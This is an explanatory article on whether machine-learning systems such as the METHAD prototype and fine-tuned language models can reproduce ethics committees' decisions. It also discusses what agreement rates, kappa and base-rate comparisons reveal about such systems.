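# Can a machine-learning system reproduce an ethics committee's decisions, and what does agreement with them show?

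## What ethics committees decide, and what it means to reproduce a decision

An ethics committee is a group of professionals and laypeople that gives an opinion on whether what doctors or researchers propose to do is ethically acceptable. Researchers have begun to build machine-learning systems that predict a committee's opinion from the facts of a case. The obvious way to evaluate such a system is to measure the share of cases in which its answer matches the committee's.

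The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Ethics Dispatch July 2026 Ask a Bioethicist* (2026) contains a teaching case that illustrates the kind of decision a system would have to reproduce. While a hospital team prepares a trauma patient, Mrs Genericson, for surgery, she tells the surgeon that she is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses any transfusion. He explains that the operation will probably fail without blood and that she would then be likely to die. She replies that she understands and would rather die. She loses consciousness before he can assess her capacity, meaning her ability to understand the choice and reason about it. Her family object to the refusal. They say she grew up Baptist, became a Jehovah's Witness only recently and had talked of leaving the faith. They attribute her refusal to fear, distress and a head injury, and they consent to the transfusion on her behalf. The surgeon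 asks for an urgent ethics consultation.

Mrs Genericson's case would be much easier if there were no doubt about her capacity. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) treats informed refusal by a patient with full capacity as a settled legal right. In 1989, Presiding Justice Mollen wrote for a New York appellate court that a lower court had erred in authorising transfusions for Denise Nicoleau, a 36-year-old pregnant nurse, against her wishes and religious beliefs. A surgeon with a patient like Nicoleau mostly needs to know the law, but Mrs Genericson's surgeon needs advice.

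In an invented example, a committee might advise the team not to transfuse, because the patient held to her refusal after hearing that it would probably kill her, and her family's account of religious doubt is not a withdrawal. It might also advise them to operate with whatever bloodless techniques the hospital has, and to reconsider if anyone finds a signed document. Another invented committee might write, just as carefully, that nobody had established her capacity and that the team should transfuse, because death is the one outcome it cannot undo.

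A system's answer can contain much less than a committee's. METHAD, the prototype adviser that Meier and colleagues built, returns a number between 0 (strongly against the intervention) and 1 (strongly in favour), and they count 0.5 or more as approval. To compare the committee with such a system, somebody first has to reduce the committee's paragraph to yes or no. This keeps "Do not transfuse" but loses the bloodless surgery and the instruction to think again.

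### Committees that advise on patients

The surgeon's request goes to a clinical ethics committee, a hospital body that advises on ethically difficult patient cases. American hospitals set up these committees partly under pressure. Hoffman and Tarzian point to a 1987 Maryland law and a 1992 accreditation rule, perhaps the greatest influence, requiring hospitals to have some mechanism for resolving ethical dilemmas in patient care.

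Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, members of a health care ethics committee act as advisers and educators and leave the decision to others (*Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions*, 2022). Patients and doctors don't have to accept a recommendation, but a doctor who departs from it should explain why. The membership should be mixed and include at least one community representative. The committee keeps its deliberations private, and it should have a standard for documenting its recommendations in the patient's medical record.

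A patient's chart may record both what the committee recommended and what the doctors did. The two can differ, and only the recommendation is the committee's decision. The AMA also expects committees in faith-based hospitals to uphold the institution's principles, and to make clear to patients and doctors that they do. The same patient could therefore properly get different advice in two hospitals. A system that learns from one hospital's files also learns that hospital's commitments.

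Questions often reach these committees in a form that invites a yes or a no. Newson (2011), in *Clinical Ethics Committee Case 16*, wrote up an emergency department's request about Louise, a woman of 29, and the question was simply whether to give her a blood transfusion. The reasoning behind an answer is harder to compress. Much of its vocabulary comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who proposed four principles in their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* of 1979:

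- Beneficence is the duty to look after the patient's welfare.
- Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, which in practice means foreseeing risks and keeping them small.
- Respect for autonomy is the duty to act in line with the patient's own choices and values.
- Justice is the duty to distribute health-care resources fairly.

Beauchamp and Childress call these principles *prima facie*, meaning that each one binds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. The principles have no fixed relative weights. The two invented committees above could both accept all four and still reach different decisions about Mrs Genericson, because they give different weight to a refusal when nobody had time to check the patient's capacity.

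### Committees that permit or refuse research

A research ethics committee reviews proposed research on people before it may start. In the United States, it is called an institutional review board. In the UK, a project that needs review cannot begin without a favourable opinion from the committee, under the Health Research Authority and devolved administrations' *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026). The members are unpaid volunteers, and a valid meeting needs at least five of them, including the chair and one lay member (someone who does not work in research).

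Ethics committees ask whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks and burdens, how the researchers will obtain consent, and what protects the participants. They do not normally re-examine the quality of the science, and they trust what applicants tell them. Law takes priority over ethics. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* bars committees from giving a favourable opinion to research they believe is unlawful. A system that learns from these decisions will therefore learn some law.

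The committee also knows things that the application form leaves out. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, report that committees in England have up to eighteen members and review about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting, which research teams attend to answer questions. A system that reads only the form has less information than the members had when they voted.

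Then there is the question of which decision to reproduce. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs research ethics review in England, lists four possible outcomes of a first review in *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* (a CTIMP is a trial of a medicine):

1. favourable
2. favourable subject to conditions
3. provisional, with a request for further information
4. unfavourable

Once the applicant has replied, the committee can no longer choose the provisional outcome, only one of the other three. For trials of medicines, the HRA does not offer an unfavourable opinion as an option at first review, so a system that returned one at that stage would be giving an answer the committee could not have given.

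Trace and Kolstoe report that committees most often give a provisional opinion, which lists the changes they want. By the time a committee gives its final opinion, the applicant may have rewritten the consent form or changed the recruitment plan. If a system sees only the original application but is scored against the final opinion, it has to predict how well the applicant will respond. Scoring against the first opinion is fairer, but many of those opinions only defer the decision.

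The meaning of an "unfavourable" opinion has changed. Since 28 April 2026, a sponsor (the organisation responsible for the study) who neither answers a request for information within 60 days nor gets an extension receives an unfavourable opinion, according to the HRA. Under the Research Ethics Service's earlier rules, the *REC Standard Operating Procedures Version 7.7*, staff would normally have treated the same silence as a withdrawal. Someone who pools cases from before and after that date and treats every unfavourable opinion as an ethical objection will misclassify some abandoned applications.

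Appeals add another wrinkle. If an applicant appeals against an unfavourable opinion and the appeal goes ahead, the HRA sends the original application to a different committee. One application can then have two answers. (How far committees differ on the same application is a large subject in its own right.)

Committee records document reasons less well than decisions. Under the *REC Standard Operating Procedures Version 7.7*, staff wrote minutes in the third person, left out verbatim comments and kept the minutes confidential. An applicant who received an unfavourable opinion got a full explanation, but the letter did not attribute points to individual members. The public got a short summary of the study and the decision. Even the minutes may not make the reasons clear. When Trace and Kolstoe read the minutes of fifteen committees that had reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine,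 they could not tell precisely why six had chosen "unfavourable" and the other nine "provisional". In a different exercise, they found minutes that recorded "no issues" under a heading but later listed issues of exactly that type among the reasons for the decision.

American boards seem no better off. In *Chat-IRB*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) complain that boards often give researchers inadequate reasons for their decisions and lack a searchable database of past ones.

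### How a system learns from past decisions

Builders who want a machine to reproduce decisions like these usually use supervised learning. They give a program many examples, each with an input and an answer, called a label, that somebody has already attached to it. Meier and colleagues illustrate this with tumour detection, where pathologists label images of tissue as healthy or abnormal. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings to bring its outputs as close to the labels as it can, so nobody has to write down the rule that connects inputs to labels.

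For an ethics committee, the input is a description of the case or the text of an application, and the label is what the committee decided. A program with enough capacity could memorise its training examples, so builders keep some cases, called held-out cases, out of training and use them only for testing. Suppose a hospital has 300 old cases with yes-or-no recommendations. The builders train the system on 200, run it on the other 100, and find that it matches the committee on 85, which is an agreement rate of 85 per cent.

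If a pathologist mislabels a slide in the tumour example, the course of the disease may eventually reveal the mistake. There is no obvious equivalent check on an ethics committee's decision. Meier and colleagues say that committee decisions "cannot be regarded as morally objective" and describe their goal as replicating, as closely as possible, what such bodies typically recommend. This kind of training moves a system towards the committee's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

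Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts, which in their plan would include a board's own past queries, discussions and decisions. People would still make the final decisions. A model like that can write out reasons as well as a verdict. But the reasons are output too, and a fluent paragraph about consent does not establish that consent affected the verdict.

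### What "it agrees with the committee" can mean

A hospital manager who hears that a system agrees with the ethics committee 85 per cent of the time could conclude that it predicts the committee's verdicts, that it reaches them for the committee's reasons, or that it makes good decisions. Each of these claims needs its own test.

Held-out cases test how well a system predicts a committee's decisions, and for some purposes prediction is enough. A researcher who wants to know whether the committee will return a draft application with questions needs only an accurate forecast, not a system with good ethical judgment.

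Showing that a system has learned the committee's reasons takes more than agreement on held-out cases. In an invented example, every patient whose refusal of blood the committee upheld happened to be a Jehovah's Witness. A system could learn only to connect that phrase with "do not transfuse" and still do well on the held-out cases, since those come from the same files. That shortcut would not cover a competent man who refuses blood because his brother died after a transfusion, although the committee's reason, that a competent adult said no, applies to him too. To catch this, a tester has to change one fact at a time and check whether the answer changes when it should.

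Trace and Kolstoe cite several earlier studies in which research ethics committees were fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in the reasons they gave. If groups of trained people reach the same verdict for different reasons, a matching verdict from a machine is weak evidence about how the machine reached it.

Agreement with a committee does not show that a system decides well. A perfect copy of the lower court in Nicoleau would have authorised the transfusions, a decision the appellate court considered wrong. A court is not an ethics committee, and a legal error need not be a moral one, but a perfect copy of either would repeat its mistakes. To find out whether a system decides well, a tester needs a standard for judging decisions that does not depend on what the committee decided.

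The tester also has to look at the cases where the system and the committee differ, because where they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. In the invented hospital above, they differ in 15 cases. If the independent standard supports the system's answer in 12 of these, the system decided better than the committee on this set of cases. If it supports the system's answer in only 3, the system decided worse, even though the agreement rate is still 85 per cent.

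## Building a system from past cases

Anyone building a system from past cases has to decide where the cases come from, how to describe them to a program, whose answer to use as the label for each case, and what kind of model to train. METHAD, the prototype clinical adviser from Munich, is a good example because Meier and colleagues published their reasons for each choice and described where the system went wrong. METHAD dates from 2022, and a team starting now would probably pick a different kind of model, but it would still have the same trouble with cases and labels.

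### Where the cases come from

Meier and colleagues considered court judgments, surveys of the public's moral preferences, and the decisions of clinical ethics committees. They ruled out courts because verdicts often turn on factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and because what is legal and what is ethical can differ. (This objection is weaker for research ethics committees, which have to apply some law themselves.) They ruled out surveys because clinical cases contain too much detail. Researchers can ask huge numbers of people whom a driverless car should spare, but a respondent would need to read a page of medical and family history to say anything useful about a patient's case.

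That left ethics committees as the source of cases. The team took its cases from seven collections published between 1989 and 2017. It chose not to use the files of its own university hospital's ethics committee because it wanted to limit regional and national influences.

One drawback of using a casebook is that editors choose cases for teaching, and the cases that teach well may be the ones with a fairly clear answer. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, which funded the project, writes in its project description, *METHAD*, that the plan was to use realistic hospital situations in which people broadly agree on the permissible solutions. A real committee probably sees a harder mix, since staff can settle many of the clear cases themselves. A system could therefore do well on casebook cases but worse in a hospital.

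Pooling cases from many places also means that METHAD does not reproduce any particular committee's decisions. Although this hardly matters for a teaching tool, it is a serious limitation for a hospital that wants to predict its own committee's advice, especially if the hospital has religious commitments that most of the casebooks don't reflect.

Confidentiality limits the use of real committee files. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) call it a key reason why few studies have looked at generative AI in research ethics review, because protocols and consent forms are too sensitive to put through cloud services such as ChatGPT. Engineering ethics cases are easier to obtain because the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States publishes those of its Board of Ethical Review. Ingraham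 and Siegel (2019) report in *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* that the public database held more than 600 cases, searchable by topic, year or keyword.

### Describing a case in twenty answers

METHAD can't read a case history. Somebody has to turn each case into answers to twenty questions, which start with the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment. The team wanted this background because an extra month of life can be a marginal gain for one patient and an excellent result for another. The remaining questions follow three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles:

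- For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each effect is, and which of the two the patient cares about more.
- For non-maleficence, the user enters how much the treatment could shorten life or make it worse, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.
- For autonomy, the user enters whether the patient is an adult, how much capacity the patient has, how closely any advance directive (written instructions for a time when the patient cannot decide) fits the present decision, and how well any surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

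If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD is supposed to use only benefit and harm. The team left out justice, so users have to settle questions of cost themselves.

Meier and colleagues settled on twenty questions as a compromise. A much longer form would take staff more time than the program saved them, and a much shorter one would produce generic advice. Leaving out an important question can also do harm. If the form didn't ask about loss in quality of life, they point out, the system would learn to recommend any treatment that extended life enough, even one that added a year but caused excruciating pain.

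Mrs Genericson's case shows how much judgement the coding takes, because nobody had assessed her capacity when she refused blood. METHAD offers four levels of capacity (not capable, marginally capable, moderately capable and fully capable) but no option for a patient nobody had time to assess. The user's choice therefore settles most of the ethical dispute before the program starts, since "fully capable" makes her refusal competent and "not capable" means her family may speak for her.

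Meier and colleagues entered the facts of each case and its label at the same time, which could have biased how they coded the facts. A coder who already knows that the decision in the casebook was to treat may unintentionally rate the patient's capacity a little lower. A new project could avoid this by having one person code the facts without seeing the decision. A second person could then code the same cases independently to show how often two careful readers differ.

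Language models could take over some of this coding. Fukataki and colleagues tested a first step by asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, to extract information from Japanese research documents, running each task ten times. GPT-4o got the research objectives and background fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the remaining runs were partly right. Both models extracted the study design and the risks and benefits to participants correctly in all ten runs.

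The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o listed from three to eight benefits to participants, averaging 5.3. With a customised prompt that specified which part of the document to use and how to lay out the answer, it listed the same two every time. A single assessor judged all the outputs, so the accuracy figures are provisional. But the number of benefits can more than double between runs, so a builder who codes cases this way should settle on a prompt and then check that repeated runs give the same values.

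### Whose answer becomes the label

METHAD's stated goal was to replicate what ethics committees typically recommend. The case collections often suggested a preferred solution, which the team used as the label. Otherwise, the institute's own ethicists supplied the decision they thought committees would most likely make, so those labels were not actual committee recommendations. Meier and colleagues do not say how many labels came from each source.

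A casebook's preferred solution may be its author's opinion, and the ethicists' answer was a forecast. Later accounts of METHAD describe the labels differently again. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, write that the model approximates the answers of their team of medical ethicists "fairly well". Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, defines METHAD's accuracy as agreement with human ethicists' judgments of the same dilemmas.

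An ethicist's prediction of what a committee will decide can differ from her own view of what is right. In an invented example, an ethicist believes that Mrs Genericson's refusal of a transfusion should stand, but has noticed that committees lean towards saving life when a patient's capacity is in doubt. So she predicts that a committee would transfuse, although she thinks that would be wrong. A system trained on her predictions learns to predict committees, while one trained on her own judgments learns her ethics. METHAD's results are therefore weaker evidence about real committees than its stated goal suggests.

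The labels also had to be numbers. Meier and colleagues explain their scoring with examples in which the ethicists' label is 0.6 or 1.0, so a label can express both whether to favour treatment and how strongly. Someone has to decide whether a committee's "on balance, we would support surgery" should be recorded as 0.6 or 0.8.

Some teams prefer not to treat committee decisions as correct answers. Fukataki and colleagues had no verified reference set to compare the models with, because nobody had checked whether the publicly available results of ethics reviews were correct. Their caution makes sense for a tool meant to be accurate, but a builder who only wants to predict a committee's decisions can use its past decisions without validating them.

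### A map with 54 connections

METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a diagram of causes that a computer can run. Its 21 points, called nodes, stand for facts about the case, principles such as autonomy, and the final recommendation, so the twenty answers don't each have their own node. Each of the 54 connections between nodes has a weight. Raising the first node in a connection raises the second if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

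At each step, a node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and applies S, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For incoming values a₁, a₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, the node's new value is S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …). The program repeats this for the whole map until the values settle, then reads the recommendation from the output node.

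A small invented map shows what the weights do. The output node has only two incoming connections, one from medical benefit and one from the patient's refusal, and both of those nodes have the value 0.9. The weight from benefit is 0.8 and the weight from refusal is −0.3. The sum is 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45, which a common S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns into 0.61. That is above 0.5, so the map recommends treatment. For the same patient, changing the weight from refusal to −1 makes the sum −0.18 and the output 0.46, so the map recommends against treatment.

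METHAD's builders chose which nodes to connect, with advice from the medical ethicists on the team, and used a genetic algorithm to set the weights. The algorithm starts with a pool of random sets of weights. It keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the labels, combines them to make a new generation, and occasionally changes a weight at random to keep the pool varied. It stops when the results are good enough or several generations pass without improvement.

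Meier and colleagues chose such a small model for practical reasons. A deep neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable connections, so it needs far more examples than they could collect and label by hand. It is also hard to inspect, whereas a person defined what every node in METHAD's map means. An ethicist can look up the learned weight between capacity and autonomy and object if it seems wrong.

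The team also added copies of its cases, each with one value changed. If changing only the patient's age changes the label, the system can learn that age matters in that situation.

### What METHAD scored

The database held 69 cases. The team trained METHAD on two thirds of them and tested it on the remaining third, then reshuffled and did this twice more, keeping the mix of case types the same on both sides. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results. METHAD agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of held-out cases. The second figure varies a good deal by type of case:

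| Type of case | Cases in the database | Agreement on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
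| All | 69 | 75% |

The mental health figure is based on three cases, so it means very little. The 60 per cent for futile treatment deserves more attention, because a hospital might want advice on disputes over treatment that doctors consider pointless.

The drop from 92 to 75 per cent is not surprising. The training set was two thirds of the 69 cases, or 46, so the genetic algorithm had more weights to adjust than cases to learn from and could easily fit the peculiarities of individual cases. Meier and colleagues do not say whether the 69 include the altered copies, or whether they always kept a case and its copies on the same side of the split. If they separated any, METHAD was trained on near-copies of some test cases, a form of leakage that would make the 75 per cent too high. Even without leakage, the figure has a wide margin of error because each split had only about 23 test cases.

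The team also measured the average gap between METHAD's output and the label, which was 0.11 in training and 0.23 on held-out cases. An answer can count as wrong even when this gap is small, as with an output of 0.45 and a label of 0.6, because the two fall on opposite sides of 0.5. An output of 0.55 counts as right when the label is 1.0, although the output is barely above 0.5 and the label means the ethicists were certain.

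In his 2026 article, Meier calls 75 per cent a good result for a first pilot study but adds that clinical use would require much higher correspondence, without saying how high. He led the project, so this is a fairly modest assessment of his own system. A higher score against the same labels would only mean that METHAD better predicts the judgments of casebook authors and Munich ethicists. Bringing it closer to the decisions of real committees would require labels from those committees.

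Language models have since scored higher than METHAD on a similar-looking measure without any training on past cases. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE* (2025), 16 models judged 30 scenarios and matched expert ethicists on whether an action was morally acceptable 86.7 per cent of the time on average. The scenarios and ethicists were different from METHAD's, so the higher score doesn't show that the language models are better. The disagreements were concentrated in the ambiguous scenarios, and ambiguous cases are the most likely to reach a committee.

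### The refusals METHAD got wrong

At first, METHAD handled cases badly when a competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment. The usual textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. For these patients, METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label, which means it rated treating them against their will much too highly.

The fault came from the training cases. When a treatment promised many more years of good life with few side effects, the label was nearly always "treat". Patients usually want such treatments, so, as Meier explains, benefit and autonomy supported the same decision in the vast majority of cases. A program can't tell from those cases whether the label is "treat" because the treatment helps or because the patient agreed to it. Only cases where the patient refused can separate the two explanations, and the database had too few of them.

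An agreement rate can hide an error like this. If the label is 0.1 and METHAD's output is 0.4, the output is far too favorable to overriding the patient, but the case counts as agreement because both numbers are below 0.5. A tester would have to check the size of the gap and examine refusals separately to notice the error.

The team fixed the fault by adding more altered cases, this time ones in which autonomy decides the answer. In an example they published, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first jumps in response to the medical benefit, then falls in response to the refusal, and the final recommendation is not to intervene. Refusal of treatment has the highest score in the table, presumably because the team took those measurements after the fix.

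The repair was sensible, but no committee had considered the added cases. The team made them by changing a value and labeled them itself, following the view of most ethicists that a competent patient's refusal stands even when the patient will die. The system therefore learned the rule from its builders through the training data, so its later success with refusals is not evidence that it found the rule in committees' decisions.

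Meier found a related fault in ChatGPT. In 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave it the case of a woman, 36 weeks pregnant and in labour, who refuses a caesarean section although a complication could endanger her and the baby. According to Meier, ChatGPT's answer implied that overriding a refusal that endangers only the patient is ethically the same as overriding one that also endangers the baby. Many people think these are very different, which is why the case is a dilemma. ChatGPT also declined to recommend either course, so a tester would have had no verdict to compare with a committee's. Meier cautions that later models may not share earlier models' faults, and this test is three years old.

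### Learning rules, or finding precedents

MedEthEx, an older project that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006, learned explicit rules from past cases. Meier and colleagues report that it never got beyond an early prototype, and they knew of no other earlier attempt at an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and the staff must either accept the refusal or challenge it. METHAD later got this dilemma wrong. A later version of MedEthEx added a scenario about reminding patients to take their medication.

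A rule of this type might read: if the patient is an adult with full capacity, follow the patient's wishes. A program can extract such rules from relatively few examples, and anyone can read and dispute them. Meier and colleagues rejected the approach because its rules treat each condition as either true or false. A patient may be moderately capable and have an advance directive that only partly fits the situation, and covering every such combination would take a very long list of complicated rules.

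SIROCCO was a program that worked with cases from an engineering ethics board. Given a new case, it searched for the principles and past cases most likely to be relevant, so that someone else could reason with them. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, starts from the problem that principles are too abstract to deduce answers from. Nobody can define "protect the public" exactly enough for a program to apply it to any bridge. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and a large collection of these links shows what the principle means in practice.

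To test this idea, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that had no information about how experts had tied principles to facts. He found that this information helped SIROCCO predict which principles and cases were relevant. SIROCCO also did better than a program that only searched the full text of the cases.

A tester would compare the precedents that a system like this retrieves with the ones experts consider relevant, and neither list is a verdict. The approach also needs more detailed records than a yes-or-no predictor does, because the board must have written down which principle it applied to which facts. Fukataki and colleagues report that some reviewers' comments in Japan are as brief as "no issues". A predictor could still use the decision in such a file, but SIROCCO's method could not use the comment.

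### Language models tuned on a board's own files

The proposal from Porsdam Mann and colleagues for research ethics boards combines learning from past decisions with looking them up. Their plan has six steps:

1. Collect the board's past applications, consent forms, queries to researchers, decision letters and minutes, along with its policies and the relevant law and literature.
2. Choose an existing language model. A smaller one with openly available weights can run on the institution's own servers, which reduces the confidentiality problem.
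3. Fine-tune the model twice, first on general material about research ethics and then on the institution's own policies and decisions.
4. Connect it to a searchable store of past decisions and guidelines, so that it can look things up while it writes.
5. Test it on benchmark tasks, have staff and board members assess its answers, and compare those answers with the board's past decisions on similar cases.
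6. Once it is in use, keep comparing its recommendations with the board's final decisions, and retrain it on the differences.

The model would screen applications for gaps, draft a preliminary review, answer members' questions, and warn the board when a proposed decision departs from the board's past decisions.

The plan differs from METHAD most in how it treats local habits. Meier and colleagues avoided their own hospital's files to keep regional influences out, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues want the model to learn the institution's values and ways of deciding. They are right to want this for predicting one board, because a model can't predict a board's decisions from data stripped of that board's habits. A model tuned this way would also process the application itself, so nobody would have to reduce it to twenty answers. But the judgements a METHAD user makes openly, such as how much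 capacity a patient has, would happen inside the model, where they are harder to inspect.

The first step may be the hardest, because a board with the poor records that Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain of would have to improve them before it had much to train a system on.

In the last step, the board's members read the model's draft before deciding, so their decision is no longer an independent label. If they start to defer to the model, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn could happen, the agreement rate will rise even if the model has not improved. A board could guard against this by having some members write down their decision before they see the draft. Retraining on the differences also treats the board as right whenever the two disagree, so the model would unlearn any good advice that the board had wrongly rejected.

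Porsdam Mann and colleagues present all this as a proposal and call for pilot studies. The Japanese project is piloting a similar tool, but Fukataki and colleagues tested only whether the models could extract information. They left comparison with human reviewers to a later phase. Neither paper reports a rate of agreement with a real board.

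## Measuring agreement with past decisions

The agreement rate is the share of held-out cases in which the system and the committee give the same decision. It can mislead because most committees make one decision far more often than the others, so a system can reach a high agreement rate by giving that decision in every case.

### Agreement rate and kappa

In an invented example, a research ethics committee has decided 200 applications, approving 180 and refusing 20. The system approves 176 of the 180, but it also approves 14 of the 20 that the committee refused.

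| | System approves | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approved | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Committee refused | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The system and the committee agree on 176 + 6 = 182 applications, or 91 per cent. A program that approved every application would agree with the committee on 180, or 90 per cent, only two fewer than the system.

Cohen's kappa, usually just called kappa, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, pₑ. To find pₑ, imagine that the system still approves 95 per cent of applications and refuses 5 per cent, but picks which ones at random. The formula is:

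kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The committee approves 90 per cent of applications and the system approves 95 per cent, so by chance both would approve 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of them and both would refuse 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.86, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. The system's agreement exceeds chance by 5 percentage points out of a possible 14. For the program that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

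A second invented system approves 166 of the committee's 180 approvals and refuses 16 of its 20 refusals. Like the first system, it agrees with the committee on 182 applications, or 91 per cent, but its kappa is 0.59. It correctly predicts 80 per cent of the refusals, compared with 30 per cent for the first system, but it also predicts refusal for 14 applications that the committee approved, compared with 4 for the first. Researchers who want a warning before they submit would probably prefer the second system, but an office that sends every predicted refusal for an extra meeting might not.

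The table of counts shows that trade-off, but the agreement rate and kappa do not. A tester should publish the table, with a separate agreement rate for each kind of decision. The first system matches 98 per cent of approvals and 30 per cent of refusals. Reporting how often a predicted refusal is right is also useful. For the first system, this is 6 times in 10.

When nearly every decision is the same, chance agreement is so high that a handful of mismatches can bring kappa close to 0. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether a language model's legal analyses contained each of four expected steps. The students agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.14. The steps were almost always there, so by the formula chance agreement must have been above 96 per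 cent. With so few missing steps, the data could hardly show whether the students would agree on when one was missing, so the low kappa doesn't mean they couldn't recognise a step.

A low kappa can mean that the system is poor, or that the record contains too few of the rarer decisions to judge it by. Readers can usually tell which from the counts.

### What a constant answer would score

Comparisons with hospital tumour boards show how much the base rate can matter. A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who decide how to treat a cancer patient. Like an ethics committee, it has a record of past decisions, and measuring agreement with them poses the same problem. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) asked four language models, all since superseded, to choose among five options for each of 107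 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer from one South Korean hospital. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 cases, surgery in 25, and radiation, surveillance or further tests in the other 5.

Always answering "chemotherapy" would have matched the board in 77 cases, or 72.0 per cent. Jo and colleagues put each case to each model four times:

| Model | Matches on the first run (of 107) | Kappa on the first run | Average agreement over four runs |
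|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 (72.9%) | 0.43 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (68.2%) | 0.37 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 (67.3%) | 0.29 | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 (48.6%) | 0.12 | 59.3% |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 77 (72.0%) | 0 | 72.0% |

On the first run, only GPT-4o did better than always giving the same answer, by one case. Over four runs, only Gemini 3 Pro did better, by less than half a percentage point. A reader told that a model "agrees with the tumour board about 70 per cent of the time" would probably not realise that always giving the same answer does as well.

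GPT-5.2 agreed with the board in four fewer cases than the constant answer did, but its kappa was 0.37. This is because it identified some of the patients whom the board sent to surgery, while the constant answer identifies none. Whether that makes GPT-5.2 better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and an agreement rate counts every mistake the same.

Jo and colleagues also report separate F₁-scores for chemotherapy and surgery. For surgery, the score combines the share of the board's surgery decisions that a model reproduced with the share of the model's surgery recommendations that matched the board's. A perfect score is 1. The chemotherapy scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, but always answering "chemotherapy" also scores 0.84. The surgery scores are the informative ones, because that constant answer scores 0 for surgery. They were mediocre, ranging from 0.40 to 0.52.

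Measured agreement also depends on how answers are sorted into categories. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment. If the board recommended immediate surgery and a model recommended chemotherapy followed by surgery, that counted as a disagreement, although both plans included surgery. Similarly, a tester should decide how to classify an ethics committee's "approve, subject to a clearer consent form" before seeing any results.

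Court cases have lopsided records as well. Raina and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced, to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. They tried three prompts on 22 freedom-of-expression cases, in 77 per cent of which the court had found a violation. The model was right in exactly 77 per cent of cases with two of the prompts, the same score as predicting a violation every time, and got one more case right with the third.

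For research ethics committees, always giving the same answer may be even harder to beat. According to the Health Research Authority's *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care* (2026), 3,801 studies received a favourable opinion from a UK committee in 2025. Calculating a base rate also requires the number of refusals. If committees had refused 200 studies that year (an invented figure), always answering "favourable" would have been right 95 per cent of the time. If the tester used opinions from first review instead, the constant answer to beat would be "provisional".

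METHAD's 75 per cent needs the same check. Meier and colleagues sort their 69 cases by type of dilemma, which doesn't show how many of the labels favoured treatment. If 50 did (another invented figure), a system that always recommended treatment would score 72 per cent.

### How precise is 75 per cent?

With few test cases, chance can change an agreement rate substantially. If we treat METHAD's 75 per cent as a single result on 69 cases, its standard error, the typical variation in such a rate between samples, is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 69, or about 0.052. Roughly two standard errors either side of 75 per cent gives a 95 per cent interval of 65 to 85 per cent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 64 to 84 per cent. A system that would agree with the labels on either two thirds or four fifths of all such cases could easily have scored 75 per cent on these.

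The interval is approximate because METHAD's figure is an average over three splits of the data, with ten models for each split. Averaging over ten models reduces random variation from training but doesn't add any cases. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the database, not for leakage or doubtful labels.

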